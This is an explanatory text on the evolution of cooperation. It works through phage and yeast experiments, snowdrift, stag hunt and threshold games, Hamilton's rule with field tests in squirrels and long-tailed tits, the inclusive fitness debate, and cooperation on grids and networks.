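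In their 2003 follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, Turner and Chao grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions, so that viruses shared proteins only with copies of themselves. More cooperative viruses evolved. This evolution changed the payoffs, so that the new viruses and the selfish ones were predicted to coexist, as in a snowdrift game. Because the new cooperators evolved among their own copies, the experiment does not show that a population of unrelated viruses would escape the dilemma by itself.

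Chao and Elena (2017), in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve from Prisoner's Dilemma to Snowdrift*, modelled another way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their model, m viruses share a cell, and each divides its effort between copying its genome and making shared proteins. They all do best if each splits its effort evenly. If more copying always means proportionally less protein, the share of effort spent on proteins evolves to 1/m when there are two or more viruses per cell, so it is one eighth in a cell with eight viruses. With three or more viruses per cell, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

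Some real viruses go further and lose the genes for making proteins altogether. Their shorter genomes are quicker to copy, but they can't reproduce without a complete virus in the same cell. When Chao and Elena allowed this in their model, the population could split into extreme defectors and strong cooperators. With eight viruses per cell, a copying advantage of just over 2% was enough to cause this split. A population of extreme defectors has a fitness of zero, so even a badly exploited cooperator does better there, which makes the game a snowdrift game. These shortened viruses appear in many dense laboratory cultures.

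### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast cells that secrete the sugar-digesting enzyme invertase keep only about 1% of the simple sugars they release. As *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* recounts, Jeff Gore and colleagues (2009) created a strain that makes no invertase and grew it together with producers. In most cases the two strains settled into a stable mixture.

*Games microbes play*, a summary by Gore, explains that 1% is enough to keep producers going because the benefits are not proportional to the amount of sugar. Suppose, for example, that a cell's growth rises with the square root of the sugar it gets, and that the sugar from a population of producers gives a growth of 1. A lone producer gets 1% of that sugar and grows at 0.1, while its neighbours get almost nothing. If everyone else produces, the same private 1% raises growth only from 0.995 to 1. If producing lowers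 growth by 0.02, producers grow faster than non-producers when they are rare and slower when they are common, and the two strains grow equally fast when about 6% of cells are producers.

If growth were proportional to sugar, the private share would always be worth 0.01, which is less than the cost of 0.02, so producers would die out. In the square-root example, producers die out if the cost is above 0.1 and take over if it is below 0.005. The same act can therefore belong to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a snowdrift game or by-product mutualism. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* reports all three outcomes for the yeast system, depending on the cost of the enzyme and the share of sugar that producers capture. Consistent with this, *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* found that cooperation in yeast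 spread when producers kept more of what they made.

Normal yeast cells also make less invertase when glucose is present, so they produce it mainly when few other cells are supplying sugar. This is the best response in a snowdrift game. However, spatial structure always helped cooperators in Gore's experiments, while models often predict the opposite.

The balance also depends on how crowded the cells are. In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, some cells build clusters that sink quickly, and single cells can attach to these clusters and sink with them without helping to build them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* found that the single cells benefit from this at high density but have trouble persisting at low density, where they meet fewer clusters. A payoff table measured at one density may therefore be wrong at another.

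### Groups in which benefits level off

In the public goods games of the previous section, every unit contributed added the same benefit, but real benefits often level off as contributions grow. The first animal to bring food to a hungry group may save lives, while the tenth may bring more than the group can eat.

Doebeli and Hauert describe a model in which each further contribution is worth a fixed fraction w of the one before. Let B be the value of the first contribution to each member, including the giver, and N the size of the group. Contributors and defectors then do equally well when the share of contributors is

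x = [1 − (c/B)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. Take B = 3, c = 1 and w = 1/2, so that the second contribution is worth 1.5 to each member and the third 0.75. In a pair, both contribute, because even the second contribution gives its maker more than it costs. In groups of four, 61% contribute, and in groups of ten, 23% do. The average number of contributors per group hardly changes, at about 2.5 out of four and 2.3 out of ten.

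Members average a payoff of 4 in either case. If everyone contributed, they would average 4.6 in groups of four and 5.0 in groups of ten. The group of ten would do better with only five contributors, averaging 5.3, because a sixth contribution costs 1 and adds only 0.94 to the ten members' combined payoff. *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) showed by experiment and mathematics that full cooperation is not always best for yeast either. The presence of defectors therefore does not necessarily mean that a group is doing badly.

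### When cooperation has to get started

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors average x, so cooperators do better only if they make up more than half the population. Mutual cooperation is stable, since a lone defector among cooperators gets 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection is also stable, since a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 instead of 0. A population can therefore be stuck with everyone getting 0, even though everyone would get 2 if all cooperated.

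Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*, had 23 pairs of dogs that lived together play a game of this type. Each dog could get food by pulling a small table alone, or the two could pull a larger table together, one by a rope and the other by a drawer handle. For 11 pairs, only the larger table held the food they liked better. The other 12 pairs could get the better food from either table. Each pair was due to play 180 trials over six days.

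In both groups, the two dogs in a pair chose the shared table together in only 5% of trials. In the 11 pairs that could get better food by cooperating, both dogs worked alone in 69% of trials. These pairs tried the shared table more at first and then gave up on it. The second dog to choose was no more likely to pick the shared table if its partner had done so.

It is doubtful that the dogs missed a better outcome that was available to them. When both dogs in these 11 pairs chose the shared table, the second dog got food only 21% of the time, because the two had to pull at the same time and with similar force. A dog working alone succeeded at least 90% of the time. Even with a willing partner, the better food would have had to be worth more than four times as much as the food a dog could get alone to justify the effort. Given the payoffs the dogs experienced, working alone may have been the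 right choice. Mendes and colleagues accept that the reward may not have been good enough. They also note that, because the dogs had minimal training, they can't tell whether the dogs failed to understand their partner's role or couldn't coordinate their pulling.

Training seems to matter a lot. In an earlier experiment, chimpanzee pairs that had learned how both options worked chose to cooperate in 91% of trials. In a different study, where players had to discover the payoffs themselves, only five of 25 human pairs settled on the stag.

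Some group tasks combine the stag hunt's difficulty in getting cooperation started with the snowdrift game's mix of cooperators and defectors. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, studied groups that produce nothing until about half the members contribute, and then produce the full amount. Contributing benefits a member only if it tips the group over the threshold. Suppose contributing lowers a member's payoff by 1 and success raises each member's payoff by 0.4N, where N is the group size. In a group of 11, success is worth 4.4, and a member tips the balance if exactly five of the other ten contribute. If half the population contributes, this happens 25% of the time, for an expected gain of 1.08, which is more than the 1 given up. In a group of nine, the expected gain is at most 0.98, so contributing always lowers a member's expected payoff.

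In groups of 11, contributors disappear if they start below about 44% of the population, but settle at about 56% if they start above it. About a tenth of people in public goods experiments match others' contributions up to about half the maximum, then give less. Otsubo and colleagues found that a single unconditional contributor is always enough to bring a group of such people over the threshold, so contributors can spread among them even from very low numbers. In simulations, the two types together kept out pure defectors in medium-sized groups.

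### Where the puzzle remains

These results remove the puzzle wherever a helper gets back more than it gives up. A rare invertase producer is not an altruist, because it grows faster than it would if it stopped producing. The puzzle remains when the return is smaller than the loss. A helper that gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 loses 0.6, and if individuals met at random, cooperators would still fall from 99% to 1%, though in about 15 time units instead of 9.2.

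Researchers can also easily choose payoffs to fit whatever cooperation they have already observed. A mixture of cooperators and defectors could be a snowdrift equilibrium or a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperators have not yet died out. To distinguish these, a researcher can start a population with very few cooperators and see whether they increase, as they should in the snowdrift game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such tests are practical with microbes but much harder with birds or mammals.

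Phi6 shows that a Prisoner's Dilemma can arise between real organisms, and that defection can then spread even though it lowers everyone's fitness. In one-shot laboratory games between people, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so nearly half of players cooperating can't be explained by the game having different payoffs. Different payoffs could explain it only indirectly, if people learned or inherited their habits in situations where contributing benefited them.

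Sterile workers are the hardest case for the snowdrift game to explain. In that game, an individual paired with a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting, because it gets a share of the benefit it creates, but a sterile ant can't turn that share into offspring of its own.

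## Kin selection

A sterile ant leaves no offspring, but its mother does, and many of her eggs carry the same genes as the ant. An inherited tendency to help can therefore spread even if helpers have fewer offspring, as long as enough of the help reaches others with the same tendency. Biologists call this kin selection. Models of kin selection omit the assumption that individuals meet at random.

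### Hamilton's rule

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with benefit b and cost c again. Suppose that with probability r a player meets somebody of its own type, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x. The average payoffs are

- b[r + (1 − r)x] − c for a cooperator
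- b(1 − r)x for a defector.

Cooperators therefore earn rb − c more than defectors. This difference does not depend on the share x, so cooperation is favored either at every frequency or at none. It spreads if rb > c, a condition that Hamilton published in 1964 and biologists call Hamilton's rule. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013) derive it the same way in *Evolution of Cooperation*.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be greater than 1/3 for helping to spread. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helpers do better than defectors by 0.5 and rise from 1% to 99% of the population in about 18 time units. Half siblings have a relatedness of 1/4, so helpers do worse than defectors by 0.25 and drop from 99% to 1% in about 37 units, compared with 9.2 under random meeting. The size of the benefit made no difference under random meeting, but it matters here, because help to half siblings would also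 spread if b were 5.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said that he would not lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so he would break even at these numbers.

### Contests between relatives

In the Hawk-Dove game, a player that meets its own type gets (V − C)/2 if it is a hawk and V/2 if it is a dove, so doves do better by C/2. Against a random opponent, hawks do better by (V − pC)/2, where p is the share of hawks. Weighting the first difference by r and the second by 1 − r, the two types do equally well when

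p = V/C − r/(1 − r).

With V = 2 and C = 6, hawks make up a third of the population if opponents are unrelated, 19% if they are as closely related as cousins, and none at r = 1/4. In general, hawks disappear once r reaches V/(V + C), the threshold Ale and colleagues found in different notation. Half siblings (r = 1/4) would therefore not fight each other here, although they would not help each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

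This formula assumes that each animal is always a hawk or always a dove. If every animal instead escalates at random with some inherited probability, the stable probability is (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). The two versions agree when r = 0, but at r = 1/4 animals in the second still escalate 20% of the time. An animal that escalates only occasionally seldom meets a relative that is also escalating, so it loses less by sharing the habit with its family.

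### What relatedness measures

In the derivation, r was a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) defines r the same way. Within families, this difference comes from inheritance. Suppose, for simplicity, that each animal has one copy of each gene, and that 90% of the population carry a gene for helping. A full sibling of a helper has a 1/2 chance of having inherited its copy from the same parent, and otherwise has the same 90% chance of being a helper as any other animal. It therefore helps with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%. The sibling of a non-helper helps with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The difference is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if only 1% carried the gene.

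When a gene for helping is common, two strangers will usually both have it, but their relatedness is still zero, because helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to receive help from a stranger. For the same reason, sharing most of their DNA does not make all humans relatives in the sense of Hamilton's rule. Relatedness depends on the population used for comparison, and it can be negative if partners are less genetically alike than two individuals drawn at random from that population.

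Field biologists estimate relatedness from family trees or from DNA. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, compared squirrels at 16 highly variable sites in the genome and used 100 adults from the same area to estimate how much two animals would match by chance. They estimated a relatedness of 0.56 between one mother and her offspring, with a standard error of 0.10, compared with the 0.5 expected from inheritance. Estimates for single pairs can differ considerably from the true value.

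### Inclusive fitness

Hamilton also expressed the idea as a quantity, inclusive fitness, that an individual can be said to maximise. It is the number of the animal's own offspring, minus those it owes to help from its neighbours, plus the extra offspring, weighted by relatedness, that its neighbours have because of its actions. Textbooks often shorten this definition; Macmillan's *There are many types of social interactions* defines inclusive fitness as the sum of direct fitness, which is the animal's own reproduction, and indirect fitness, which comes through relatives.

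Inclusive fitness calculations can give the wrong answer if they don't subtract the offspring an individual has because of relatives' help. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate this with a gene that makes full siblings (r = 0.5) help each other, at a cost of c = 1 to the helper and a benefit of b = 1.5 to its siblings. Since rb − c = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, the gene declines. But helpers tend to have siblings who help, so each helper also receives about 0.75 more than a non-helper does. Adding that to the total gives +0.5 and the false prediction that helping spreads, because it counts the same extra offspring twice, once for the parent and once for the relative who helped.

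### Field tests

To test Hamilton's rule in the wild, a researcher needs r, b and c for the same animals. Researchers usually count young, and a parent's relatedness to its own young is 1/2, so each one it loses counts as 1/2.

North American red squirrels live alone on territories that they defend with calls. Gorrell and colleagues followed 2,230 litters in the Yukon over 19 years and saw five cases in which a nursing female took in another female's pup. All five adopters were relatives of the pup, which would have happened only 1% of the time if the nursing females nearby had been equally likely to adopt. Another 29 litters lost their mother and were not adopted, although at least one nursing female lived close by. Only two of these litters had a relative among the nursing females nearby.

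An extra pup lowers the survival of the others in the litter, and Gorrell and colleagues used this to calculate rb − c. It was positive for all five adoptions, at 0.0882, 0.0441, 0.0079, 0.0002 and 0.0002, and −0.0217 for the two relatives who did not adopt. The two largest values belong to females who had lost their own litters and so had no other pups to put at risk. Two others are practically zero, and the remaining one, 0.0079, depends on a DNA estimate of r = 0.368 with a standard error of 0.158. With 0.25, the minimum from the family tree, it would have been about −0.017. The contrast between orphans with and without relatives nearby is better evidence than the individual sums. It is also unclear how squirrels that hardly ever touch each other recognise their kin. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female already recognised the orphan's mother before the mother died.

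Long-tailed tits all try to breed each spring, but predators destroy most of the nests. Some birds whose nests fail then bring food to another pair's chicks. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated that each helper increases the number of sons that survive to breed by 0.292. Helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the chicks, so this gave them an indirect fitness benefit of 0.0467. Easing the father's workload added another 0.0012. Helping also cut the helper's chance of surviving the year by 23 percentage points, a cost of 0.0287 on the same scale. The benefit therefore exceeded the cost by about two thirds.

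The cost estimate is less certain than the benefit estimate. Helpers survived at a rate of 56%, compared with 24% for birds that had a relative to help but did not. Hatchwell and colleagues think that birds in poor condition don't help, and they inferred that 79% of the helpers would have survived if they had saved their energy. At the lower end of the benefit's confidence interval, a helper adds 0.11 sons, worth about 0.018, which would not cover the cost.

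Male wild turkeys court females in partnerships, and the subordinate male does not mate. *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys* (Krakauer, 2005) used genetic data to show that subordinates gain more through the dominant male's extra offspring than they give up. A class summary from the University of Maryland puts the net gain, rb − c, at 1.7. This assumes that a subordinate courting alone would have done about as well as other solitary males.

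In *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, Bourke (2014) found 12 studies of natural populations that estimated relatedness, benefit and cost. In ten, helping reduced the animals' own number of offspring. Of these, the benefits outweighed the costs in five, and in three more only in some years or group sizes. In one case, benefits and costs were equal. In the last, workers of a halictid bee lost more than they gained, possibly because the queen manipulates them. In two species of paper wasp, joining another female's nest was beneficial in small groups but not in larger ones.

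Sibly and Curnow (2017), in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, used genetic models to show that altruists and non-altruists can coexist indefinitely near the break-even point of Hamilton's rule. Results near that point therefore do not count against the rule.

### Competition among relatives

In the derivation, a helped partner's extra offspring did not compete with other young. But if young animals stay close to home and the area has room for a fixed number of adults, siblings compete with each other for places. In the extreme case, an animal that helps raise three more siblings only displaces three other local young, which may also be siblings.

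Wild and West modelled this for pairs of players. Let m measure how well the population mixes, from close to 0 when hardly anyone moves to 1 when everyone does. If the effects of helping simply add up, cooperation spreads when

r(b − s) > c + s, where s = (1 − m)(b − c)/2.

Each helpful act adds b − c offspring to the pair's total. A share 1 − m of these compete locally, and s is the resulting loss to each of the two players. With b = 3 and c = 1, s is simply 1 − m. If the population mixes completely, r must exceed 1/3 as before. This threshold rises to 0.6 at m = 1/2, which rules out help between full siblings, and approaches 1 as m approaches 0. Staying at home therefore surrounds an animal with relatives but also makes them its competitors. In their simulations, Wild and West found that less mixing made cooperation harder despite the higher relatedness.

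Competition among relatives can also favour a different kind of altruism, in which an animal moves away and frees a place for a sibling, at the risk of dying on the journey. In Wild and West's model, if each patch holds a single parent that reproduces by cloning and a fraction μ of the young that leave die on the way, the stable share of young that leave is 1/(1 + μ). For example, when half of those that leave die, the stable share is two thirds.

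Field studies should therefore check where the helped young end up. Hatchwell and colleagues judged that competition was negligible in long-tailed tits, because the birds have no territories, nearly all find mates, and survival hardly falls when the population is large.

### Sterile workers

A worker ant helps its mother raise more siblings instead of raising its own offspring. If the queen mates with only one male and the colony raises equal numbers of males and females, a worker's average relatedness to its siblings is 1/2, the same as a parent's to its young. In ants, bees and wasps, males grow from unfertilised eggs, so this average combines a relatedness of 3/4 to sisters and 1/4 to brothers. A worker then breaks even if the colony raises one extra sibling for each offspring the worker gives up. A guarded nest or a shared food store could easily let the colony raise more than that. If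 the queen mates equally with two males, the average falls to 3/8, and the worker breaks even only if the colony raises four extra siblings for every three offspring given up.

Consistent with this, Bourke reports that comparisons across species link both helping at the nest and sterile workers to monogamy and high relatedness. Honeybee queens today mate with many males, which lowers relatedness in the hive, but this probably evolved after workers had lost the ability to live alone and so had little to lose by helping.

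Sterility can be inherited because the queen has the same genes as her workers. In many species, the food a larva receives determines whether it becomes a queen or a worker. A gene that makes badly fed larvae stay and work reaches the next generation through their well-fed sisters, who become queens.

Workers would still be better off as queens. Wild and West calculate that when r = 1/2, a breeder does twice as well as its only helper. In some termite colonies, which have more than a million workers, the queen's inclusive fitness is about a million times that of a single worker. But a worker can seldom become queen of an established colony. Hamilton's rule compares helping with the realistic alternative, which is often to found a nest alone and probably fail.

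### The dispute over generality

In 2010, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist Edward O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature*. Their most contentious claim, according to *Hamilton's rule and its discontents*, was that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), a reply with 137 signatories, accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence (Birch and Okasha, 2015), but did not persuade them.

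Much of this dispute is about what b and c mean. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are constants, so help is worth 3 to the recipient and costs the helper 1 whatever the other player does. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, note that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up in this way. Costs and benefits don't add up this way in the snowdrift game of the previous section. With b = 3 and c = 1, a driver who shovels alone gains 2, and a driver who sits while the other shovels gains 3. If both shovel, each gains 2.5 rather than the sum of these gains, 5.

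van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, deals with this by adding a term for the interaction. For pairs the rule becomes

r b₁ + [r + (1 − r)x] b₂ > c.

Here b₁ is the payoff a defector gains when its partner cooperates, c is the payoff a cooperator loses when its partner defects, and b₂ is the extra effect on payoff when both cooperate. Only cooperators experience b₂, and only when their partner also cooperates, which has probability r + (1 − r)x. The b₂ term therefore has its own relatedness, which changes as cooperators become more common.

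In the snowdrift game, b₁ = 3, c = −2 because shovelling alone leaves a player better off, and b₂ = 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. With r = 0, cooperators increase while they make up less than 80% of the population, which gives the same equilibrium as before. With r = 1/10 the equilibrium is 91%, and above r = 1/6 everybody cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma b₂ is zero, so the ordinary rule applies. Other curved relationships need other terms. For example, Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that if benefits level off as a partner gives more help, the rule needs a term for the square of the partner's contribution.

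Defenders of the general rule keep a single b and a single c by fitting a straight line to the data. They define b and c as the slopes that best relate an individual's number of offspring to its partner's genes and its own. With these definitions, rb > c is true whenever a trait spreads, whatever the payoffs. But the slopes can change with the trait's frequency. In the snowdrift game with random meeting, the fitted cost is 2.5x − 2, where x is the fraction of cooperators, so it rises from −2 when cooperators are rare to 0.5 when everybody cooperates. Allen points out that the method makes no new predictions, since one has to know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the line.

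van Veelen adds that being right about the direction of selection can't be a reason to prefer the ordinary rule. A rule that ignores partners altogether also gets the direction right if one refits its single coefficient each time. The better test is whether the coefficients stay constant as the population changes. It follows that asking whether Hamilton's rule holds in some species is not a meaningful question. Researchers should ask how fitness depends on the behaviour of both partners and choose the version of the rule that fits.

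This argument seems right for strong interactions like the snowdrift game, where b₁, b₂ and c stay the same as cooperators spread but the slopes of the straight line change. It matters less when the effects are small or the measurements rough. Bourke defends the simple rule as an approximation in a field where exactness is almost impossible, and the uncertainty in b, c and r is already large for the squirrels and tits. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that, in experiments with evolving robots, the simple rule always accurately predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots violated several of its assumptions.

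In 2019, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions objected to subtracting the offspring an individual owes to others, as Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness requires. A termite queen can't reproduce without workers, so the subtraction leaves her with no offspring to count, as if no termite should ever become a queen. Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring as well as its effects on relatives.

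Wild and West answered in November 2026 that the subtraction covers only help that differs from the population average. Every queen has workers, so their help stays in the sum. Folk inclusive fitness also makes the double-counting error described above. Fromhage and Jennions knew this and proposed asking instead how the total would change if the individual alone acted differently. But in the examples Wild and West worked through, this correction leads back to ordinary inclusive fitness. Hamilton wrote that "all components" due to the social environment should be removed, so the objection is fair to his wording, though not to the way modellers have used it.

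### Help between unrelated individuals

When r is zero, rb − c equals −c, so no benefit is large enough to make helping spread. Some help to non-relatives may be a by-product of help to kin. A substantial proportion of long-tailed tit helpers feed unrelated chicks and seem to gain nothing from it. The birds recognise relatives by calls they learn when young, and natural selection can favour a habit that is beneficial on average even if it sometimes leads them to help non-relatives. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* similarly suggests that an orphan in dire need could have triggered normal parental responses in a bat that adopted an unrelated pup, especially in captivity.

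Kin selection does not explain every case of cooperation. Male lance-tailed manakins, like male turkeys, court in pairs, and the subordinate rarely fathers chicks. But *Adaptive advantages of cooperative courtship for subordinate male lance-tailed manakins* (2007) found that the partners were unrelated and that subordinates later benefited directly. Kinship also can't explain why some superb starlings help unrelated group members. It doesn't directly explain why nearly half of the players in one-shot laboratory games cooperate with strangers. At most, people could have inherited the habit from ancestors who lived mainly among kin, and only if those kin did not compete too closely with each other.

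The derivation of Hamilton's rule does not require r to come from common ancestry. Cooperators also gain if something else, such as living next to one another, makes them meet more often than they would by chance.

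## Neighbours and networks

Most of a plant's seeds land close by, and a bacterium that divides leaves its copy beside it. If individuals interact only with their neighbours, many cooperators will have other cooperators around them, even if they can't recognise relatives or remember what anyone did. Cooperators inside a cluster can earn more than the defectors along its edge, which is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation.

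### Cooperators on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid of squares. May describes the rules in *Necessity and Chance* (1995). Each square holds one player, which either always cooperates or always defects. In every round a player plays against its eight neighbours and itself, which makes sense if each "player" is a group that holds a territory. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each square then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbours.

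When T = 1.85, a lone cooperator gets 1, from playing itself, while the defectors around it get 1.85, so it disappears. A cooperator deep inside a cluster gets 9. Along a straight border, a cooperator meets six cooperators (counting itself) and gets 6, while the defector opposite meets three and gets 5.55, so the border moves into the defectors' territory. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors meets five cooperators and gets 9.25, more than any cooperator can get, so defectors spread from that corner.

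Cooperators advance along straight borders if 3T is less than 6, and defectors advance at corners if 5T is more than 9. Both happen when T is between 1.8 and 2. Clusters of each type then grow, collide and break up indefinitely, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8% from almost any starting point. If players met at random with these payoffs, defectors would take over.

This game is a little milder than a real Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. May reports that a small positive payoff for mutual defection makes no important difference. Cooperators and defectors also coexist if players have four or six neighbours, if they sit at irregular distances, or if the highest scorer wins only with some probability.

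The range of payoffs that allows coexistence can be narrow, however. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, describes simulations of the game with benefit b and cost c on a grid of 100 by 100 players with four neighbours each. Each player compares itself with one random neighbour and may copy that neighbour if it earned more. Cooperators survived only if c/(b − c) was below about 0.076, which means the benefit had to be more than about 14 times the cost.

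### The number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), replaced the grid with any fixed network. Each individual plays with the k others it has links to. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances in proportion to their fitness. This is death-birth updating. Selection then favours cooperation if

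b/c > k.

To see why, suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because neighbours often descend from the same ancestor, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these than the defector does, which gives it an extra b. It also loses c for each of its k neighbours. The individual that died had helped both or neither, so it makes no difference. The cooperator is therefore ahead by b − kc.

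With four neighbours and c = 1, the cooperator is behind by 1 if b = 3 and ahead by 1 if b = 5. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, b = 3 would be enough to put the cooperator ahead. The condition b/k > c, where k is the number of neighbours, looks like Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/k.

Without selection, a single newcomer takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation, in the sense used here, if a lone cooperator among defectors takes over with probability greater than 1/N and a lone defector among cooperators does so with probability less than 1/N. In a population of 100, a favoured lone cooperator still has only slightly more than a 1% chance of taking over.

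The derivation assumes that N is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning the game has only a small effect on fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulated runs per case, in populations of 100 and 500. In these populations b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially when k was large. The rule also held approximately when individuals had different numbers of neighbours, with k as the average.

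People may know hundreds of others but have strong ties to only a few. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links of different strengths and replaces k, the number of neighbours, with an "effective degree" that takes those strengths into account.

### How neighbours replace each other

The rule depends heavily on death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. A cooperator then competes with a defector next to it. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both receive the same help and only the cooperator gives any, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc however large b is. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities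 for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that if everyone has the same number of neighbours, birth-death updating never favours cooperation under weak selection, whatever the initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

Other assumptions give thresholds in between. If individuals from time to time either keep their strategy or copy a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness, b/c must exceed k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues also cite a 1998 model by van Baalen and Rand in which some sites are empty. There, rare cooperators increase if b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1). For four neighbours and c = 1, the thresholds are:

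| How strategies spread | Cooperators need | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deaths, neighbours compete for the site | b > 4 | No | Yes |
| Some sites are empty | b > 5.3 | No | No |
| Players keep their strategy or copy a neighbour | b > 6 | No | No |
| Players copy one random neighbour that earned more, on a grid | b > 14 | No | No |
| Births depend on payoff, offspring replace a random neighbour | Impossible | No | No |

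These thresholds are not strictly comparable, since some concern a lone cooperator's chance of taking over and others whether cooperators increase or persist. But b = 3 is too small in every row, although it was large enough for help between full siblings. A biologist therefore needs to know how individuals compete, as well as how many neighbours each one has. A forest in which storms fell trees at random and the surrounding trees seed the gaps is probably closer to death-birth updating than a crowded film of bacteria in which fast-growing cells push their neighbours aside.

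### Why the snowdrift game is different

Hauert and Doebeli showed in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, where it pays to cooperate if the partner doesn't. Until then, spatial structure had seemed to help cooperation in general. With a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of about 2.25, 40% of players would cooperate if they met at random, but only about 20% do on Hauert's grid. Above a cost of about 2.4, cooperators disappear from the grid, though nearly a third of players would cooperate under random meeting. The grid increases cooperation only when the cost is very low.

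The difference comes from the shape of the clusters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator among defectors only loses, so cooperators survive in compact blocks with short borders. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours gets 1 from each, 4 in total, while each neighbour gets 3, so cooperators can spread into defectors' territory one at a time. But a defector with cooperators on three sides gets 9, and none of those cooperators can get more than 7, so the gaps between them do not fill up. The cooperators form a network of thin threads, which Doebeli and Hauert describe as filament-like. Nearly every cooperator in a thread touches defectors, who profit from the contact.

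Gore's yeast did not follow this prediction, but Hauert mentions two observations that fit it. Meerkats, whose alarm calls cost little, cooperate all the time, while musk oxen, which may lose the chance to breed if they back down, often fight seriously. This is weak evidence for an effect of space, because the snowdrift game in which players meet at random also predicts more cooperation when the cost is low.

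### Uneven environments

The models so far assume that help is worth the same everywhere. Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026) dropped this assumption in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*. In their model, half the sites are rich and half are poor, and cooperators on rich sites provide a larger benefit. If the average benefit is 5, the most extreme case has a benefit of 10 on rich sites and 0 on poor ones. Individuals die at random, and neighbours compete for the empty site.

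A lone cooperator's chance of taking over depends on how rich and poor sites are arranged. When they form separate regions, the chance rises by about 4% on a square grid and 8% on a ring. When they alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, it falls by about 5%. These are relative changes, so a 1% chance on the grid becomes 1.04% or 0.95%. The threshold for b/c hardly changes.

The effect on speed is much larger. On a ring with separate rich and poor regions, simulated populations got stuck with about half the individuals cooperating, even with an average b/c of 8 to 16, far above the threshold of 2. Presumably cooperators held the rich half and could not get established in the poor half. A biologist who finds a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors may therefore be seeing a stalled takeover by cooperators.

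### Promises that bind nobody

People often tell each other that they will cooperate, and experimenters find that this helps even when nobody has to keep the promise. In a standard evolutionary model such talk should make no difference, because it doesn't change any payoffs. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, modelled it with four types of player:

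- unconditional cooperators, who promise to cooperate and always do
- conditional cooperators, who promise, but cooperate only if the partner promises too
- silent defectors, who promise nothing and always defect
- deceivers, who promise and then defect.

Thinking about what to do slightly reduces the payoffs of conditional cooperators and deceivers. When everyone can meet everyone and payoffs matter a lot, cooperation fails and silent defectors take over. If thinking doesn't reduce payoffs, deceivers take over instead.

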